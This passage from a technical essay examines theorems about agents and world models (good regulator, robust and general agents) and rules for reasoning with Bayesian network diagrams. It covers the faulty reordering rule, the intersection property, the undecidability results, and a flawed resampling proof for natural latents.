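The result depends heavily on the last condition. Suppose S is 0 or 1, and the probability that S = 1 is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on X. If the regulator only has to guess S, it should always guess 1 and has no reason to store anything. Suppose instead that Y is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if S = 1. At a price of 0.65, the regulator should buy unless the probability is 0.6, and at 0.8 it should buy only if the probability is 0.9. If both prices can occur, M must distinguish all three cases. If only 0.65 can occur, M needs to record only whether the probability is 0.6.

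A regulator that stores the posterior has enough information from X to decide optimally, but it could still decide badly, so the converse is false as a claim about what regulators do.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, still make a claim about every good regulator, but they change the meaning of "model". They call an agent a good regulator if there is at least one non-empty set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C when the room starts at 20°C can meet this definition even if it fails to do so when the room starts at 5°C. They prove that an observer can interpret any such agent as having beliefs about which environment states are possible, and as updating those beliefs consistently with its sensory input.

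These beliefs may be trivial. If every state is acceptable, the observer can always attribute to the regulator the belief that anything is possible. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and use it to explain why simple agents that seem to have no model are not counterexamples. They also say that the model depends partly on the observer's interpretation. The theorem is therefore more general than Conant and Ashby's, but it doesn't imply that a regulator knows anything useful.

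### Robust agents and the missing arrows

Two theorems from Google DeepMind are stronger claims about what agents must know. The slogan of the earlier one, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), is that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as setting it to 0 or reversing it.

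The full theorem concerns influence diagrams with one decision D and one utility node U. It assumes that no variable is both downstream of D and upstream of U, and that the best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. For almost all such diagrams, the optimal policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all variables upstream of U.

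We can infer probabilities from an agent's policy. For example, suppose Y is 1 with an unknown probability p above one half, and the agent earns 1 for guessing Y correctly. We tell the agent that with probability q nobody has interfered, and that otherwise someone has set Y to 0. An optimal agent guesses 1 as long as pq is above one half. If it switches to guessing 0 when q falls below 0.625, then p must be 0.8. To find out whether another variable X affects Y, we can hide X from the agent, set X to each of its values in turn and see whether p changes.

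The agent must know which change has occurred and respond optimally to changes in all the environment's variables, including ones it can't observe. A reader who takes "robust" to mean that an agent copes with a few unfamiliar situations will think the paper proves a much stronger result than it does. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes still have some causal knowledge, but how much is an open question.

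The diagrams show the assumption about D only as missing arrows. In the diagram of a prediction task, the label Y affects the features X, the agent sees X and predicts Y, and the loss depends on the label and the prediction. No arrow leads from the prediction to X or Y. Anyone who knows the rules can see that these arrows are missing, but nothing marks their absence as a premise of the theorem.

This premise matters because the graphical criterion rules out instrumental control incentives for every variable exactly when it holds. The theorem covers a system that classifies images but not a recommender system that may gain clicks by changing a user's opinions. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases and say that the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper whose title states that extension,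 *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

"Almost all" also excludes some ordinary cases. Richens and Everitt illustrate the exceptions with U = D + Y, where Y has mean zero and another variable affects only its variance. But the best decision in that example never depends on the environment, so their second assumption already excludes it. A better example is U = DY + W, where D is 0 or 1 and Y can be positive or negative. The agent needs to know about Y, but W adds the same amount to its utility whichever decision it makes, so it can respond perfectly to every intervention without knowing anything about W. Randomly chosen utilities would almost never separate in this way, but people who design utility functions often add terms together.

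For approximately optimal agents, the paper proves that one can recover an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret when the regret is small. Regret is the expected utility the agent loses compared with an optimal policy. The recovered graph may omit arrows for weak effects, so a missing arrow doesn't establish that there is no effect, whereas it would in a causal graph known to be correct.

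The paper also proves a converse, that a causal model of the environment is enough to work out optimal policies for any utility function over its variables and any such change. This result is about what information is sufficient, so an agent could have the model and still plan badly, or not use it at all.

### General agents and long goals

The later theorem varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can see the full state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, each state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 −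 δ times that of the best possible policy.

The theorem says that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof extracts the estimates by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability. We could ask the agent to make the door open either at most k times in n attempts or more than k times, and have it indicate its choice with its first action. An optimal agent switches its choice when k is near the median number of openings, so dividing that k by n gives an estimate of the probability.

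The bound is informative only for fairly long goals. If P is one half, n is 2 and the agent is optimal, the permitted error is about 0.71, which is worse than always guessing one half. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it falls to about 0.07. For a transition with probability 0.01, the same agent's permitted error is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn about rare transitions, which is a significant gap if those transitions are the dangerous ones.

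The requirement to handle many goals is essential. *How much information does an optimal policy contain* considers an agent that maximises a single reward function in an environment with N states and m actions. Its policy carries N log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward function that isn't constant. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities. (The proof of the 2025 theorem needs only n suitably chosen goals, so "every goal" in its statement is stronger than necessary.)

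Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for next-step goals places no useful bound on any single transition probability. Their further claim that no procedure can even partially determine the probabilities from this policy is slightly too strong. If the agent presses the left button whenever the goal is to open the door at the next step, we learn that the left button is at least as likely to open it as the right one, though both probabilities could be close to 0 or close to 1.

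In their experiments, with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The extracted models still had low average error when the agents did well on average. This suggests that the worst-case premise is stricter than necessary, at least in small random environments. The proof also assumes full observability, though, judging by its title, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result.

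The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). "Contain" is a safer verb than "need", as long as it means only that someone could compute the model from the policy. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. A table listing an action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem.

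As with the 2024 theorem, the converse is only partly true. An accurate model is enough to compute good policies, but an agent with such a model may make planning errors and fail the competence test. The extraction procedure might then fail to recover the model, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

Competence inside a model doesn't imply competence in the world either. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) turns this into a test of the model. Suppose an agent achieves at least 1 − δ of the best possible success rate in the model but less than 1 − γ of the best possible rate V in the real environment, with γ greater than δ. Let nΔ bound the difference that the model's errors can make to the probability of achieving a goal of depth n. Combining the paper's inequalities gives

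Δ > (γ − δ)V / [(2 − δ)n].

For instance, if V is 0.9 and an agent achieves 90% of the best rate in the model but less than half of it in reality on goals of depth 10, then Δ is at least 0.019.

"World model" also means different things in the two DeepMind papers. In the 2024 paper it is a causal graph with its probabilities, and in the 2025 paper it is the probability of each next state after each action. If a state consists of two variables, X and Y, the same transition probabilities are almost always compatible with both X → Y and X ← Y at a given moment. An agent can therefore plan perfectly for every goal without knowing the arrow's direction, but it would need to know the direction to adapt when someone intervenes on X.

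## Rules for changing diagrams and their unstated conditions

Like theorems about agents, the steps of a diagrammatic proof rest on premises that the figures leave out. Each step needs a rule for deriving one Bayesian network from others, and each rule has conditions. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* sets out the rules behind the natural-latent proofs. They are the Frankenstein rule, the stitching rule, factorisation transfer, a group of minor "bookkeeping" rules, and two simple rules, one of which re-roots a chain so that it starts from a different node.

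### The Frankenstein rule

The Frankenstein rule starts with two diagrams that the same distribution satisfies. It builds a new one by giving each variable all of its incoming arrows from one diagram or the other. The rule requires an ordering of the variables in which every arrow of both diagrams runs from an earlier variable to a later one.

Suppose a distribution satisfies both the collider A → C ← B and the chain A → B → C. Every arrow in both diagrams points forward in the order A, B, C, so we can take each variable's incoming arrows from either diagram. Taking B's from the collider, where it has none, and C's from the chain, where it has only the arrow from B, gives B → C with A unconnected. This means A is independent of B and C together, which neither original diagram implies on its own. Taking B's arrows from the chain and C's from the collider instead gives a graph with arrows between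 all three pairs, which rules out no distribution.

To prove the rule, number the variables X₁, …, Xₙ in the shared order. If P satisfies a diagram with this order, then

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

Xₙ comes last, so it is nobody's parent and appears only in the final factor. Summing over its values removes that factor and leaves P(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) equal to the product of the others. Dividing the first equation by the second gives P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = P(xₙ | parents of xₙ), wherever the left side is defined. Repeating this for Xₙ₋₁ and so on down the list gives, for every i,

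P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

A diagram with a given order is therefore equivalent to n separate equations, one for each variable. If P satisfies two diagrams with the same order, both sets of equations hold, and we can choose either equation for each variable. By the chain rule, the product of the chosen right-hand sides is P(x₁, …, xₙ), so P factorises according to the new diagram. This diagram has no cycle because all its arrows run forwards in the shared order. The same proof works for three or more diagrams.

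Two glued coins, A and B, show why the order matters. They satisfy both A → B and B → A. If we take A's incoming arrows from A → B and B's incoming arrows from B → A, the new diagram has no arrows, so it implies that the coins are independent even though they always match.

### The stitching rule

The stitching rule combines diagrams that cover different but overlapping variables. The example in the post is a control system. One diagram covers the system's internals X together with its sensors and actuators Y, and another covers Y together with the environment Z. To join them along Y, we also need the diagram X ← Y → Z, which makes Y a "Markov blanket": the internals and the environment are independent given the sensors and actuators. Then

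P(x, y, z) = P(x, y) P(y, z) / P(y),

and each of the original diagrams factorises one of the terms in the numerator.

In the stitched diagram, the variables in X keep their incoming arrows from the first diagram, and those in Z keep theirs from the second. Each variable in Y takes its incoming arrows from whichever diagram gives it a parent outside Y. The rule applies only if no variable in Y has such a parent in both diagrams and a single ordering of the variables is consistent with both.

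Without the blanket, the result can be false. Let X and Y be independent fair coins and let Z = X xor Y. Any two of the variables are independent, so X and Y satisfy a diagram without arrows, and so do Y and Z. Joining the two diagrams would imply that all three variables are mutually independent, but any two determine the third.

The condition on outside parents is also necessary. Suppose X, Y and Z are all copies of one coin toss. The diagrams X → Y, Z → Y and X ← Y → Z then all hold. But if Y's incoming arrow comes from X, nothing connects Z to the rest, and the stitched diagram wrongly implies that Z is independent of X and Y.

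### Factorisation transfer and bookkeeping

Factorisation transfer applies to two distributions, P and Q, over the same variables. If Q satisfies a diagram exactly and D(P ‖ Q) is at most ε, then P satisfies the diagram with an error of at most ε. The bound holds because the error of P is its divergence from the product of its own conditional probabilities, and no other distribution that factorises in the same way is closer to P. When ε is zero, P and Q are identical and the rule is trivial.

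The limit can be very loose. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and someone models two flips of it as independent flips of a fair coin. D(P ‖ Q) is about 1.06 bits, so the rule allows up to that much error for the diagram with no arrow between the flips. The actual error is zero because the real flips are also independent.

The bookkeeping rules cover what follows from a single diagram. We can add an arrow or merge two nodes, as long as this creates no cycle, and we can read off an independence by d-separation. The original list also let us reorder any complete subgraph (a set of nodes with an arrow between every two of them), as long as this created no cycle. This seems reasonable, because a complete graph on its own rules out no distribution, whichever way its arrows point.

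### A proof made of diagrams

The post illustrates the rules by proving the stochastic version of the theorem on mediators and redundant latents. For two observables, the premises are the mediation diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂, the redundancy diagrams X₁ → X₂ → Λ′ and X₂ → X₁ → Λ′, and the extra diagram Λ ← X → Λ′, where X is the pair (X₁, X₂).

The proof has four steps.

1. Stitch the mediation diagram to X₁ → X₂ → Λ′, with X as the blanket. X₁ and X₂ keep their arrows from Λ, and Λ′ keeps its arrow from X₂.
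2. Add an arrow from Λ to Λ′. Now Λ, X₂ and Λ′ form a complete subgraph, which we reorder as Λ′, Λ, X₂. The only parent of X₁ is still Λ.
3. Do the same with the other redundancy diagram. The result again starts with Λ′ → Λ, but now the only parent of X₂ is Λ.
4. Apply the Frankenstein rule, with the arrows into X₁ from step 2 and those into X₂ from step 3.

The final diagram has arrows from Λ′ to Λ and from Λ to X₁ and X₂, so Λ separates Λ′ from the observables, which is the theorem's conclusion.

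### Reordering can remove a collider

Oliver Sourbut, a commenter on the post, tried to prove the theorem with fewer rules and found a proof that never used the premise Λ ← X → Λ′. The proof had to contain an error, because the theorem is false without that premise. The earlier example shows this, with three fair coins X₁, X₂ and Λ, and Λ′ = Λ xor X₁. John Wentworth replied with a similar counterexample using bit strings and traced the error to a step that reordered a complete subgraph.

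Sourbut then found a much smaller case. In A → B ← C, the nodes A and B form a complete subgraph, so the rule allows us to reverse the arrow between them and get A ← B ← C. Let A and C be independent fair coins and let B = A xor C. The collider requires only that A and C are independent, so it holds exactly. The chain requires

P(a, b, c) = P(c) P(b | c) P(a | b).

Each factor on the right is one half, so the product is 1/8 for all eight combinations of values. The true distribution gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations in which b = a xor c, and zero to the rest. The chain's error is therefore log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/8) = 1 bit. This is as large as it could be, because the chain makes A independent of C given B, when in fact B and C determine A.

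The same thing went wrong in Sourbut's proof. For two observables, the proof begins by adding Λ to the diagram X₁ → X₂ → Λ′, with arrows into Λ from all three variables, which is harmless. Λ, Λ′ and X₂ now form a complete subgraph, and the proof reverses the arrow from Λ′ to Λ. But X₁ also has an arrow into Λ, and no arrow connects X₁ to Λ′, so the reversal removes the collider X₁ → Λ ← Λ′. The new diagram implies that Λ′ is independent of X₁ given Λ and X₂. With the three coins, this is wrong by one bit. The missing premise would have prevented the error by allowing us to delete the arrow from Λ′ to Λ before reordering anything.

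The post now marks the rule as wrong, but notes that it still holds when no arrows enter the subgraph from outside. In that case, the factors for the subgraph multiply to the joint distribution of its variables, which the chain rule can expand in any order. The complete subgraph in step 2 above has no incoming arrows, so the theorem's proof still works.

If arrows do enter the subgraph, we can add arrows so that all its nodes have the same outside parents, provided this creates no cycle. Reordering is then safe, but the extra arrows weaken the diagram. In the small example, we would have to add an arrow from C to A before reversing A → B, and the resulting graph rules out no distributions. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl gave a general test in 1990. Two graphs allow the same distributions if and only if they have arrows between the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders, counting only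 colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them.

In October 2024 Wentworth replaced the bookkeeping list with a single rule. If every distribution that satisfies diagram G exactly also satisfies diagram H, then for any distribution P, the error of H is no greater than the error of G. To prove this, let Q be the product of P's conditional probabilities for G. Q satisfies G, so it also satisfies H, and factorisation transfer then bounds P's error on H by its error on G. Anyone can check the condition using d-separation on G, and the faulty reordering fails that check because B does not block the path between A and C in the collider. The appendix to the 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell has this general rule and no separate rule for reordering.

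### The diagrams must cover the same variables

Sourbut had earlier made a different mistake by applying the Frankenstein rule to one diagram without Λ′ and another without Λ. The post states the rule for a distribution over X₁, …, Xₙ that satisfies "two different diagrams", but leaves it implicit that both must include all n variables. The proof depends on this because each of its equations conditions on every earlier variable, and a diagram that omits some of them gives no such equation.

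The coins with Z = X xor Y are a counterexample here too. The diagram for X and Y has no arrows, and neither does the diagram for X and Z. Someone who applied the Frankenstein rule carelessly would take Y from one diagram and Z from the other, and conclude that all three coins are independent.

Sourbut's remedy was a new rule for adding a missing variable to a diagram. The variable goes last, with arrows to it from all the others. This is always allowed because it assumes nothing about the new variable. The two coin diagrams then become X → Z ← Y and X → Y ← Z. They have no shared order, because Y comes before Z in the first and after it in the second, so the Frankenstein rule no longer applies. The faulty reordering rule would have removed this safeguard by allowing us to reverse the arrow from Z to Y.

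Sourbut also suggested treating the rules as a deductive system in which each statement is a graph with an error bound and constrains only the variables in that graph. A rule is sound if its conclusion is true of every distribution that satisfies its premises. This covers much of the earlier checklist for a diagram logic, and it would have exposed both problems, because testing a rule for soundness requires specifying which variables each graph covers. The system may also make stitching unnecessary. Sourbut derived the stitched diagram in the theorem's proof from the Frankenstein rule, the node rule and a rule for splitting merged nodes, but only sketched an argument for the general case.

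### The intersection property

Another invalid step is to conclude from the two redundancy diagrams for a latent Λ, X₁ → X₂ → Λ and X₂ → X₁ → Λ, that Λ is independent of both observables. The diagrams only let us ignore either observable once we know the other, and the Frankenstein rule doesn't let us combine them to ignore both. If we re-root the first diagram as X₁ ← X₂ → Λ, both diagrams fit the order X₂, X₁, Λ. But the rule requires Λ to take its incoming arrow from one of them, so Λ always keeps a parent.

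Statisticians call this inference the intersection property. It fails when X₁, X₂ and Λ are all the same fair coin toss. Either observable determines Λ, so both diagrams hold exactly, but Λ is not independent of the observables.

The inference is valid under positivity. For any pair of values x₁ and x₂ that can occur together, the two diagrams give

P(λ | x₁) = P(λ | x₁, x₂) = P(λ | x₂).

If every pair of values (x₁, x₂) can occur, then P(λ | x₁) equals P(λ | x₂) for all x₁ and x₂. Keeping x₂ fixed while x₁ varies shows that P(λ | x₁) is the same for every x₁, so it equals P(λ). Λ is therefore independent of both observables together. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) notes that the property also holds for continuous variables with a strictly positive density. In the example with one coin toss, the proof fails because heads on X₁ never occurs with tails on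 X₂.

*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) describes a condition weaker than positivity that is enough for the inference to be valid. The condition is that a certain graph is connected. The graph has a point for each value of X₁ and each value of X₂, and a line joins two points if their values can occur together. For example, X₁ could be whether it is raining and X₂ whether the street is wet. If rain always wets the street, rain never occurs with a dry street, which violates positivity, but the other three pairs are possible and connect all four points.

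If the graph has several separate pieces, either observable alone determines which piece we are in. Boege gives a theorem that Λ is then independent of the observables once we know the piece. An exactly redundant latent therefore gives information about the observables only through the piece. Because each observable determines the piece, the piece itself satisfies the deterministic version of redundancy, and a stochastic redundant latent can add only noise to it.

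Under positivity, an exactly redundant Λ is independent of the observables. Conditioning on it leaves their distribution unchanged, so it can mediate only between observables that were already independent. A proof that assumes positivity therefore does not apply to any interesting exact natural latent, though approximate ones can still exist. For example, if two fair coins differ on average once in a thousand tosses, every combination of results is possible, yet the result of the first coin satisfies both redundancy diagrams to within about 0.011 bits.

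The intersection property is easy to confuse with two similar inferences, which also conclude that Λ is independent of X₁ and X₂ together.

| Premises | Does the conclusion follow? | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Λ is independent of X₁, and of X₂ given X₁ | Always | Contraction |
| Λ is independent of X₁ given X₂, and of X₂ given X₁ | Under positivity | Intersection |
| Λ is independent of X₁, and of X₂ | Not always, even under positivity | Composition |

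The earlier Frankenstein example was a case of contraction. Composition fails when X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins and Λ equals X₁ xor X₂ nine times in ten. All eight combinations of values are possible. Neither coin alone gives any information about Λ, but the two together predict it with 90% accuracy. Boege points out that intersection and composition are converses of each other, given the basic rules of conditional independence. Both hold for Gaussian variables whose covariance matrix is invertible, so intuitions from linear models are unreliable here.

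### No finite list of axioms

Contraction is one of four basic rules. The others are that independence is symmetric, that a variable independent of a pair is independent of each member, and that such a variable is also independent of each member given the other. All four hold for every distribution, and they still hold when every independence is conditioned on the same additional variables. Researchers long believed that some finite list of such rules would be complete, meaning that the rules would be enough to derive every independence that follows from a given set of independences.

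Milan Studený proved in 1992 that no such list exists. Nooitgedagt's *Conditional Independence* (2008) gives an accessible version of the proof, which uses variables X₁, …, Xₖ arranged in a ring and one more variable, X₀. If X₀ is independent of each variable in the ring given the next one, then X₀ is also independent of each variable given the previous one.

To see why, write I(A; B | C) for the conditional mutual information, which is never negative and is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C. The information that X₀ carries about two neighbours can be split in two ways:

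I(X₀; Xⱼ₊₁) + I(X₀; Xⱼ | Xⱼ₊₁) = I(X₀; Xⱼ) + I(X₀; Xⱼ₊₁ | Xⱼ).

When these equations are added around the ring, the unconditional terms cancel because they have the same total on both sides. The conditional terms must therefore have equal totals too. Those on the left are all zero by assumption, so those on the right add up to zero. Since none of them is negative, they are all zero.

The implication needs every premise in the ring. If we drop any one, some distribution satisfies the rest and has no other independences except trivial ones and those that follow by symmetry. A rule with fewer than k premises therefore can't derive anything new on a ring of k variables. In any finite list of rules, some rule has the most premises, and the list can't derive the implication for a ring with more variables than that rule has premises.

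Restricting the distributions doesn't necessarily help. In *Gaussian Conditional Independence Relations Have No Finite Complete Characterization*, Sullivant (2007) proves that no finite set of rules completely characterizes conditional independence among Gaussian variables. The proof uses sets of n independences that together imply another, which no smaller part of the set implies.

Studený (2020), in *Contribution of František Matúš to the Research on Conditional Independence*, describes complete lists of rules for two narrower kinds of statement, unconditional independence and functional dependence. Functional dependence needs only three rules: a set of variables determines each of its subsets, determination is transitive, and a set that determines two others determines them jointly. A complete set of rules therefore exists for arguments that use only doubled-node diagrams, such as Y ←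 X → Y.

### No algorithm for two diagrams

The implication problem for conditional independence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can take an arbitrary list of independences and always determine correctly whether they imply another one. Cheuk Ting Li's *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication* (2022) and Kühne and Yashfe's *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids* (2022) proved this independently. Their results also rule out relying on an infinite list of axioms with steps that a computer could check.

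*On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024) notes that the implication problem is decidable if each variable has at most a fixed number of values. A computer can therefore try larger and larger limits, and it will eventually find a counterexample to any false implication. If there were a sound and complete set of rules whose steps a computer could check, a second search through all possible proofs would eventually find a proof of any true implication. Running the two searches side by side would then settle every case, which is impossible, so no such set of rules exists.

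*A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (Li, 2024) brings the result much closer to diagram proofs. D-separation quickly determines whether one diagram implies another, but whether two diagrams together imply a third is undecidable, even if all three have the same variables. No algorithm can merge two diagrams into a richer diagram, or any other data structure, that would let us answer every question about independence as d-separation does for one graph.

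In the comments on *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether someone could fully classify rules of this kind. To make the question precise, she proposed asking how hard it is to compute whether one diagram follows from several others. Li's theorem answers that version of the question. The bookkeeping rule is complete for a single premise, but no checkable set of rules for combining diagrams can be complete.

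This doesn't cast doubt on any particular rule. The Frankenstein rule has been proved, so a proof that uses it correctly is as good as one in algebra. But to show that a diagram doesn't follow, one has to find a distribution that satisfies the premises and not the conclusion, such as the xor coins for the faulty reordering, and failing to derive the diagram isn't enough.

The undecidability results also require an unlimited number of variables. For any fixed number, there are only finitely many possible implications, so a complete list of the valid ones exists in principle, even if nobody knows it. A more general problem is to determine which sets of independences can occur together. According to *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (2026), researchers have solved it only for up to four variables. The theorem about Λ, Λ′ and two observables involves four variables, so adding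 a third observable would take it outside that range.

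## When a diagram holds only approximately

The rules for changing diagrams are simplest when every diagram holds exactly, but most natural latents of interest are only approximate. A proof about them must start from diagrams with small errors and show that the final diagram's error is also small.

### Carrying an error through a proof

The error of a diagram is a KL divergence, which the chain rule splits into one term per variable. If we number the variables so that every arrow runs forwards, the error is

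Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; earlier variables that are not parents of Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

Each term measures how much a variable still depends on the earlier variables that the diagram lets us ignore. Wentworth and Lorell use these terms to prove an approximate Frankenstein rule. The new diagram takes each variable's term from one of the old diagrams, so its error is at most the sum of the old diagrams' errors. In the earlier example, the collider A → C ← B has error I(A; B) and the chain A → B → C has error I(A; C | B). The combined diagram, B → C with A unconnected, has error I(A; B, C), which is exactly the sum of the two.

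Another rule applies when X determines Y with error ε, meaning that H(Y | X) is at most ε. If a diagram containing X has error ε′, we can add a copy of Y to it as a child of X, and the new diagram's error will be at most ε + ε′. The copy adds error only if Y still depends on the other variables once X is known, and that dependence can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about Y, which is H(Y | X).

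These rules give an approximate version of the theorem that a mediator Λ determines every redundant latent Λ′. The mediation diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂ holds with error ε_med. Attaching one copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂ adds at most ε_red per copy. In the resulting diagram, Λ d-separates the two copies, so Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′ holds with an error of at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the earlier example of Carol's coin, Λ is the bias and Λ′ is the median of the first batch. Mediation is exact and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so the theorem bounds the median's entropy given the bias by 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Only one of the two redundancy diagrams has any error, the one for the second batch, so tracking their errors separately reduces the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual value is about 0.041 bits. Most of the gap between the first bound and the actual value comes from using the same ε for both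 diagrams.

An error in bits is also easy to misinterpret. If the entropy of Y given X is low, then some function of X equals Y with high probability, because the chance that the best guess is wrong is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves this open, saying in a footnote that low entropy "may or may not" imply it. For Carol's two batches the bound is 2.9%, and the medians differ about 1.8% of the time. However, a high chance of guessing Y correctly from X does not imply low entropy. If Y is a random string of a million bits, and X is a copy of Y except that once in a thousand times it is an unrelated string, then X equals Y 99.9% of the time, yet the entropy of Y given X is about 1,000 bits.

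### The resampling theorem

Suppose Λ satisfies both redundancy diagrams, X₁ → X₂ → Λ and X₂ → X₁ → Λ, to within ε. If we replace Λ with a variable Λ′ sampled from P(Λ | X₂) using only X₂, the first diagram holds exactly for Λ′ by construction. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* presented a proof that the second diagram also holds for Λ′, with an error of at most 9ε.

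The post describes this claim as intuitive but "surprisingly tricky to prove". The diagrams make it look obvious. If ε is zero, X₂ contains all the information the observables carry about Λ, so Λ′ has the same joint distribution with the observables as Λ, and both diagrams hold exactly. If ε is small, one would expect resampling to change very little. The post's proof has three steps.

1. Replace Λ by a variable that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error in the theorem by p, so it is enough to prove the theorem for arbitrarily small errors.
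2. When the errors are that small, replace each KL divergence by its second-order approximation, which is 2Σ(√P − √Q)². The sum is the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q.
3. Hellinger distance is ordinary Euclidean distance between square roots of probabilities, so it obeys the triangle inequality. Three steps of length at most √(ε/2) connect the two distributions in the conclusion. Their distance is therefore at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

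Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake in October while trying to improve the bound. They write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) that finding the flaw took about 20 hours of working through the proof, and verifying it took several more days. Their first counterexample had a ratio above 10, and with Lorell's help they found others in which the ratio grows without limit.

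The mistake is in step 2. The approximation works only if the ratio P/Q is close to 1 for every outcome. Step 1 makes the errors small without changing those ratios, because it only makes the informative outcomes rarer. For example, suppose P gives some outcome a probability of 100z, and Q gives it z. However small z becomes, the outcome's contribution to the KL divergence stays about 2.2 times the approximate value, and a more extreme ratio makes the discrepancy worse. Steps 1 and 3 are valid, although Gillen had commented under the original post that step 1 "feels like magic".

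### Why KL divergence allows this

A counterexample needs only three binary variables. Let X₁ be a fair coin with values 0 and 1. Let X₂ equal X₁, except that with overall probability δ, X₁ is 0 and X₂ is 1. Let Λ be 1 if X₁ is 1 and a second fair coin lands heads, and 0 otherwise.

X₁ contains all the information about Λ that is in the observables, so the diagram X₂ → X₁ → Λ has no error. The other diagram has an error only when X₂ is wrong, which happens with probability about δ. In that case, Λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given X₂ alone, but certain to be 0 given both observables. The KL divergence between these two distributions is 1 bit, so the total error is about δ bits.

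Now resample from X₂. When X₂ makes its mistake, Λ′ is 1 half the time. But someone who sees only that X₁ is 0 gives Λ′ = 1 a probability of about δ. The diagram X₂ → X₁ → Λ′ therefore treats as almost impossible something that happens in half of these cases, and the charge for that is unlimited. Its error is about

δ × [½ log₂(1/δ) − 0.28].

If δ is one in a million, this is about 9.7δ, which exceeds the supposed bound of 9ε. If δ is one in a trillion, it is nearly 20δ. The theorem assumes that every combination of values is possible, but we can satisfy that assumption by giving the impossible combinations here a tiny probability, which hardly changes the errors.

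KL divergence heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something that happens, and penalizes it much less for giving probability to something that doesn't. The premises contain the second kind of error, and resampling turns it into the first. The new error still goes to zero with δ, so resampling approximately preserves redundancy in this example. But no fixed multiple of ε bounds the new error, and the ratio of the new error to ε grows so slowly that a numerical search could easily miss the problem. Wentworth and Lorell's own search had suggested that a bound of about 8ε would be enough.

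At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a version that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M).

M gives every outcome at least half the probability that either P or Q gives it, so neither log ratio can exceed 1 bit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also symmetric, and its square root satisfies the triangle inequality. In the example above, the ratio of the new error to the old one stays close to 1.8 however small δ is.

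Let ε₂ be the Jensen–Shannon error of X₁ → X₂ → Λ and ε₁ the error of X₂ → X₁ → Λ. After resampling from X₂, the first diagram has zero error and the second has error at most (2√ε₂ + √ε₁)². If both errors were originally ε, this bound is again 9ε. The proof uses much the same three steps as before but no longer needs an approximation. It also gives a similar bound for the mediation diagram.

The proofs of the approximate Frankenstein rule and the rule for attaching copies both use the chain rule for KL divergence. The new measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, has no such chain rule, so an author can't simply use the repaired theorem as a step in a longer diagrammatic proof. Lorell left open whether to change the measure throughout the theory.

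The mistake in the August theorem was in the algebra. Every diagram meant what it appeared to mean, and the proof didn't misuse any rule for changing diagrams. But the diagrams made the claim look obvious, partly because its exact version is true and trivial. An ε written under a diagram also doesn't show that the size of the error might depend on how rare some outcome is.

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

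*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, published the day after the resampling post, used that post's result to prove a more important theorem. Under this theorem, if two observables have a stochastic natural latent with small errors, they also have a deterministic one with comparably small errors.

The exact version is easy to prove because, as noted for the intersection property, an exact stochastic latent can only add noise to a value that each observable determines, and that value is itself a deterministic natural latent. The approximate version was still unproved after four months of work and had a $500 bounty. The attempted proof first resampled the latent to make one redundancy diagram exact. It then considered latents for which no error could be reduced without increasing another, and merged some of their values, which was supposed to leave a function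 of the observables. The proof failed because the resampling step failed, and Wentworth explained in the comments that the merging doesn't always work without that step.

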